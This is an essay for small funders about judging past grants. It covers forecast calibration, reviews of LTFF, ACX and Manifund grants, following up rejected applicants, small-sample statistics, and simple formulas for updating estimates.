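Forecasts of more than 90% were the most clearly miscalibrated, as only slightly more than half of those events happened. There were only eight such forecasts, but if each event really had a 90% chance, three or more of the eight would fail to happen only about 4% of the time. GiveWell found a milder version of the same error in 198 forecasts. Events its researchers thought likely happened a little less often than they expected, and events they thought unlikely happened a little more often. A small funder with no record of its own could reasonably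 start by moving its most extreme forecasts towards 50%.

Prieto warns that forecasters usually scored their own forecasts and may have decided unclear cases in their own favour. Two small funders could reduce this risk by scoring each other's forecasts. The unscored forecasts may also differ from the scored ones, since many were about grants that were still running.

### How some past grants turned out

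Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked grants that the LTFF made in November 2018 and April 2019. By the time of his review, the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, mostly without contacting anyone, and compared what he found with what the fund had hoped for. He left out five grants because of conflicts of interest.

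| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%, which he found disappointing, though he thought it might be right for a fund that takes risks. The figures in his table are a little higher, with 11 of the 23 grants (48%) and 41% of the money in the top two rows. If all six grants with little information had met expectations, the success rate by number of grants would be 74%.

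Those six grants received more money than any other group, so the missing information matters. Sempere at first took silence as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some grants, he found that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The results of such projects are therefore as hard for outsiders to see as their merits were at the start.

He also found that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better. That supports using track records, but he judged people partly by what he could find online, and established people probably have more online to find. The finding also rests on one person's reading of 23 grants, a small fraction of those the fund made.

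The ACX Grants updates cover more projects but rely mainly on the grantees' own accounts. The programme spent about $3 million over two rounds. Many grantees didn't reply to the request for an update, partly because it went to their spam folders. The organiser had missed that one funded team had been replicating psychology papers for years and had finished eleven.

Grantees also rated themselves from 1 to 10 in an earlier follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants project updates*, with 5 meaning about as well as expected. A small funder can easily copy this question but should also ask for something it can check, since grantees who want more money have a reason to rate themselves generously.

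The organiser's conclusions from the 2025 updates would favour A. People with good credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. Applicants who wrote well tended to succeed, and those who were hard to understand were less likely to, even when their ideas seemed good. Many of the best projects had made progress quickly.

These are useful impressions from someone who has read a lot of applications, but they may reflect how well people describe their work as much as how well it went. The organiser called the point about good writing "really self-serving", and raised a similar doubt about lobbyists, who may just be better than scientists at sounding successful. If the funder judges results by reading updates, people who write well benefit twice, first in the application and again in the update. It would be fairer to have someone who has seen neither look at the work itself.

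### The argument over a video game

In *Review of past grants*, Nicolae (2024) criticised a single LTFF grant. In July 2022 the fund gave $100,000 to Lone Pine Games for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no sign of the game.

The grant's main evaluator agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and that they probably wouldn't make it again. They added that most young projects of this kind produce nothing, and that the fund had approved this one when money was plentiful and good projects were hard to find. Another manager guessed that the grant had been below the fund's bar even in 2022. The fund hadn't paid in stages, but one of its staff believed the developer had put in the promised hours.

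One commenter complained that a fund that expects most of its grants to fail can never count anything as a mistake, so it can't learn from its mistakes. This is a fair objection to tolerating failure without keeping records. Another commenter suggested addressing it by separating two risks. A game may well not change anyone's mind, but a developer who takes money to make one should nearly always produce it. If the evaluator had written "85% chance of a playable game, 5% chance that it brings several people into the field", the missing game would have counted against the first forecast and hardly affected the second.

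Even a finished game might have been hard to judge. The commenters discussed *Universal Paperclips*, an earlier game about AI that attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of it. The grant's evaluator knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000, but neither of them had done a survey.

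Nicolae chose this example and said many others were worse but didn't list them, so it doesn't show how often the LTFF's grants failed. An LTFF staff member agreed that the fund should publish more reviews, and said it had commissioned some work on this but was unhappy with the results.

### Successful grants that changed little

A funder could score well on every forecast of success and still waste its money, because a grantee's success doesn't show what would have happened without the grant. When Sempere rated a grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, he noted that average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, but also that Miles was getting around $12,000 a year from supporters, so the fund couldn't claim all the credit.

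In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Manifund's Jesse Richardson looked at both questions for six of Manifund's grants. Four regrantors had given $143,200 to the people who went on to found Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training. Timaeus later got $500,000 from SFF, along with other funding. Richardson thought it would probably have received this anyway, but that Manifund's grants let it start several months earlier. The founder agreed about the head start and was "pretty sure" that having public early backers had also helped Timaeus raise money later.

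Richardson thought well of three other organisations but considered their grants a poorer fit for regranting. The research group Epoch AI, SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, and a project of the Center for AI Safety had each received $100,000 or more. Manifund's Austin pointed out that these were large grants from single, very busy regrantors to established groups that already had money. The regrantor who backed SaferAI replied that SaferAI couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money and had few other options. Manifund picked all six cases while raising money for the programme, so they are more useful as examples of what to ask than as evidence of how often its grants matter.

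Later funding from other donors is easy to misread. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* describes a regrantor who was the first donor to nearly all of his grantees, most of whom later received significant funding from others. His grants may have helped them prove themselves, or the other funders might have supported them anyway. A funder can ask later donors when they first heard of the project and whether the earlier grant affected their decision.

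### Following the applicants who were turned down

The funder can see how good a grantee's project was, but not whether someone else would have paid for all of it if the funder had rejected it. When the funder does reject an applicant, it can see whether anyone else pays. Estimates of *p*, the chance of other funding, are therefore much easier to check for rejected applicants than for grantees.

A small funder can do this with little effort by listing the ten rejected applications it came closest to funding and writing to the applicants after a year to ask what they did, who paid for it, and whether it can see the result. Borderline rejects are the most useful because they most resemble the weakest grantees. The funder should ask for permission on the application form and promise that the answers won't affect future applications. It should write twice, since people who did well are probably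 more likely to reply to a funder that rejected them.

Suppose five of ten borderline grantees complete a good project. Of ten borderline rejected applicants, three complete one with other money and one does so unpaid. If the two groups were about equally promising, the grants led to about one extra good project, although a funder who followed only its grantees would count five. The estimate of one extra project leaves out displacement, so the true benefit is somewhat larger.

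The replies will mean different things depending on why the funder said no:

| What happened to the reject | What the funder can learn |
|---|---|
| Someone else paid, and it went well | The estimate of quality may have been too low |
| Someone else paid, and it failed | The estimate of quality may have been right |
| Nobody paid, but the applicant did it anyway | A grant would have added less than the whole project |
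| Nobody paid, and it never happened | Other money was scarce, but the project's quality remains unknown |

The last row contains the most serious mistakes, and the funder can't count them. It can only ask what the applicant did instead, and perhaps get an expert to reread the old plan.

If A finds other money and does well, the funder hasn't made a mistake, because it expected this when it declined A. The funder should doubt its judgement of quality only if a project it rejected as weak does well.

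A commenter on the video game grant suggested that a fund might reasonably spend 2% to 8% of its budget on evaluation. For someone who gives away $200,000 a year, 2% is $4,000, enough for 40 hours of work at $100 an hour. Spending half an hour on each of ten grantees and ten rejected applicants would take ten of those hours, and the remaining $3,000 could pay someone else to examine the most important results.

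### What a small sample can show

If one grant in ten succeeds greatly, the chance that a funder making 20 independent grants sees no great success is

0.9²⁰ = 0.12, or 12%.

If each grant has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, a funder would need to make 29 grants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one succeed. If the grants all depend on the same thing, such as one law passing, the chance of seeing no successes is higher.

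Luck can look like skill for the same reason. One advantage Manifund sees in regranting is that it can give more money to regrantors who make good grants. But if all regrantors were equally good at choosing, and each made 20 grants that each had a one-in-ten chance of great success, about 12% of them would have no great successes and 13% would have four or more. Manifund also publishes the reasoning behind each regrant, so it can partly avoid this problem by checking whether regrantors were right for the reasons they gave.

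Comparing types of applicant is just as hard. Suppose a funder supports ten projects with polished proposals and ten with poor ones, and each project has a 50% chance of success. The two groups would still differ by three or more successes 26% of the time. A funder who saw six projects with polished proposals succeed and three with poor ones might conclude that presentation matters a lot, when the gap could easily be due to chance.

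But a few cases can reveal a large error. If the funder gave each of ten rejected projects a 20% chance of finding other money and six found it, that result would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Funders can also pool their records, or check more frequent events such as whether grantees finished what they promised.

### What to change

If several rejected projects that the funder thought were weak do well with other money, it should check its notes for what counted against them. Perhaps most had no track record or a confusing proposal. It should then give that sign less weight and reconsider similar applicants. To reassess how much weight to give presentation, it can recalculate the ratio used earlier, counting rejected projects as well as funded ones. If poor proposals turn out to be equally common among good and bad projects, B's chance of being good should have stayed at 38%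 instead of falling to 24%.

If many grantees would have found money anyway, the funder's estimates of *p* were too low. It should raise them for that kind of applicant, but not all the way to the new figure, because the sample is small. One simple rule is

new estimate = (*m* × old estimate + *k*) / (*m* + *n*),

where *k* of the *n* applicants it followed found other money, and *m* is how many cases the funder thinks its old estimate was worth. With an old estimate of 20% worth ten cases, and six of ten rejects finding other money, the new estimate is (2 + 6) / 20, or 40%. For a project worth 2 units per dollar, where money released elsewhere is worth 0.5, the value of a grant falls from 1.7 to 1.4. That is still above the bar, but the funder might now look for applicants with fewer options, or offer money earlier than others can.

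Poorly presented projects sometimes fail for reasons that were visible at the start, such as having no first step or no one who could do the technical work. In that case, the funder has been too forgiving and should make its test stricter. The ACX organiser found that doubts about whether a cool idea would lead to something useful after a promising early result were almost always correct. For example, a group making open-source vaccines mostly fizzled out after the COVID-19 pandemic became less urgent, which the organiser thought should have been predictable.

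Such reasons are easy to find afterwards, though, so the funder should check whether it wrote the doubt down when it made the grant, and whether the same doubt appears in its notes on projects that succeeded. If B fails because its founder falls ill, the funder has no reason to be harder on the next confusing proposal.
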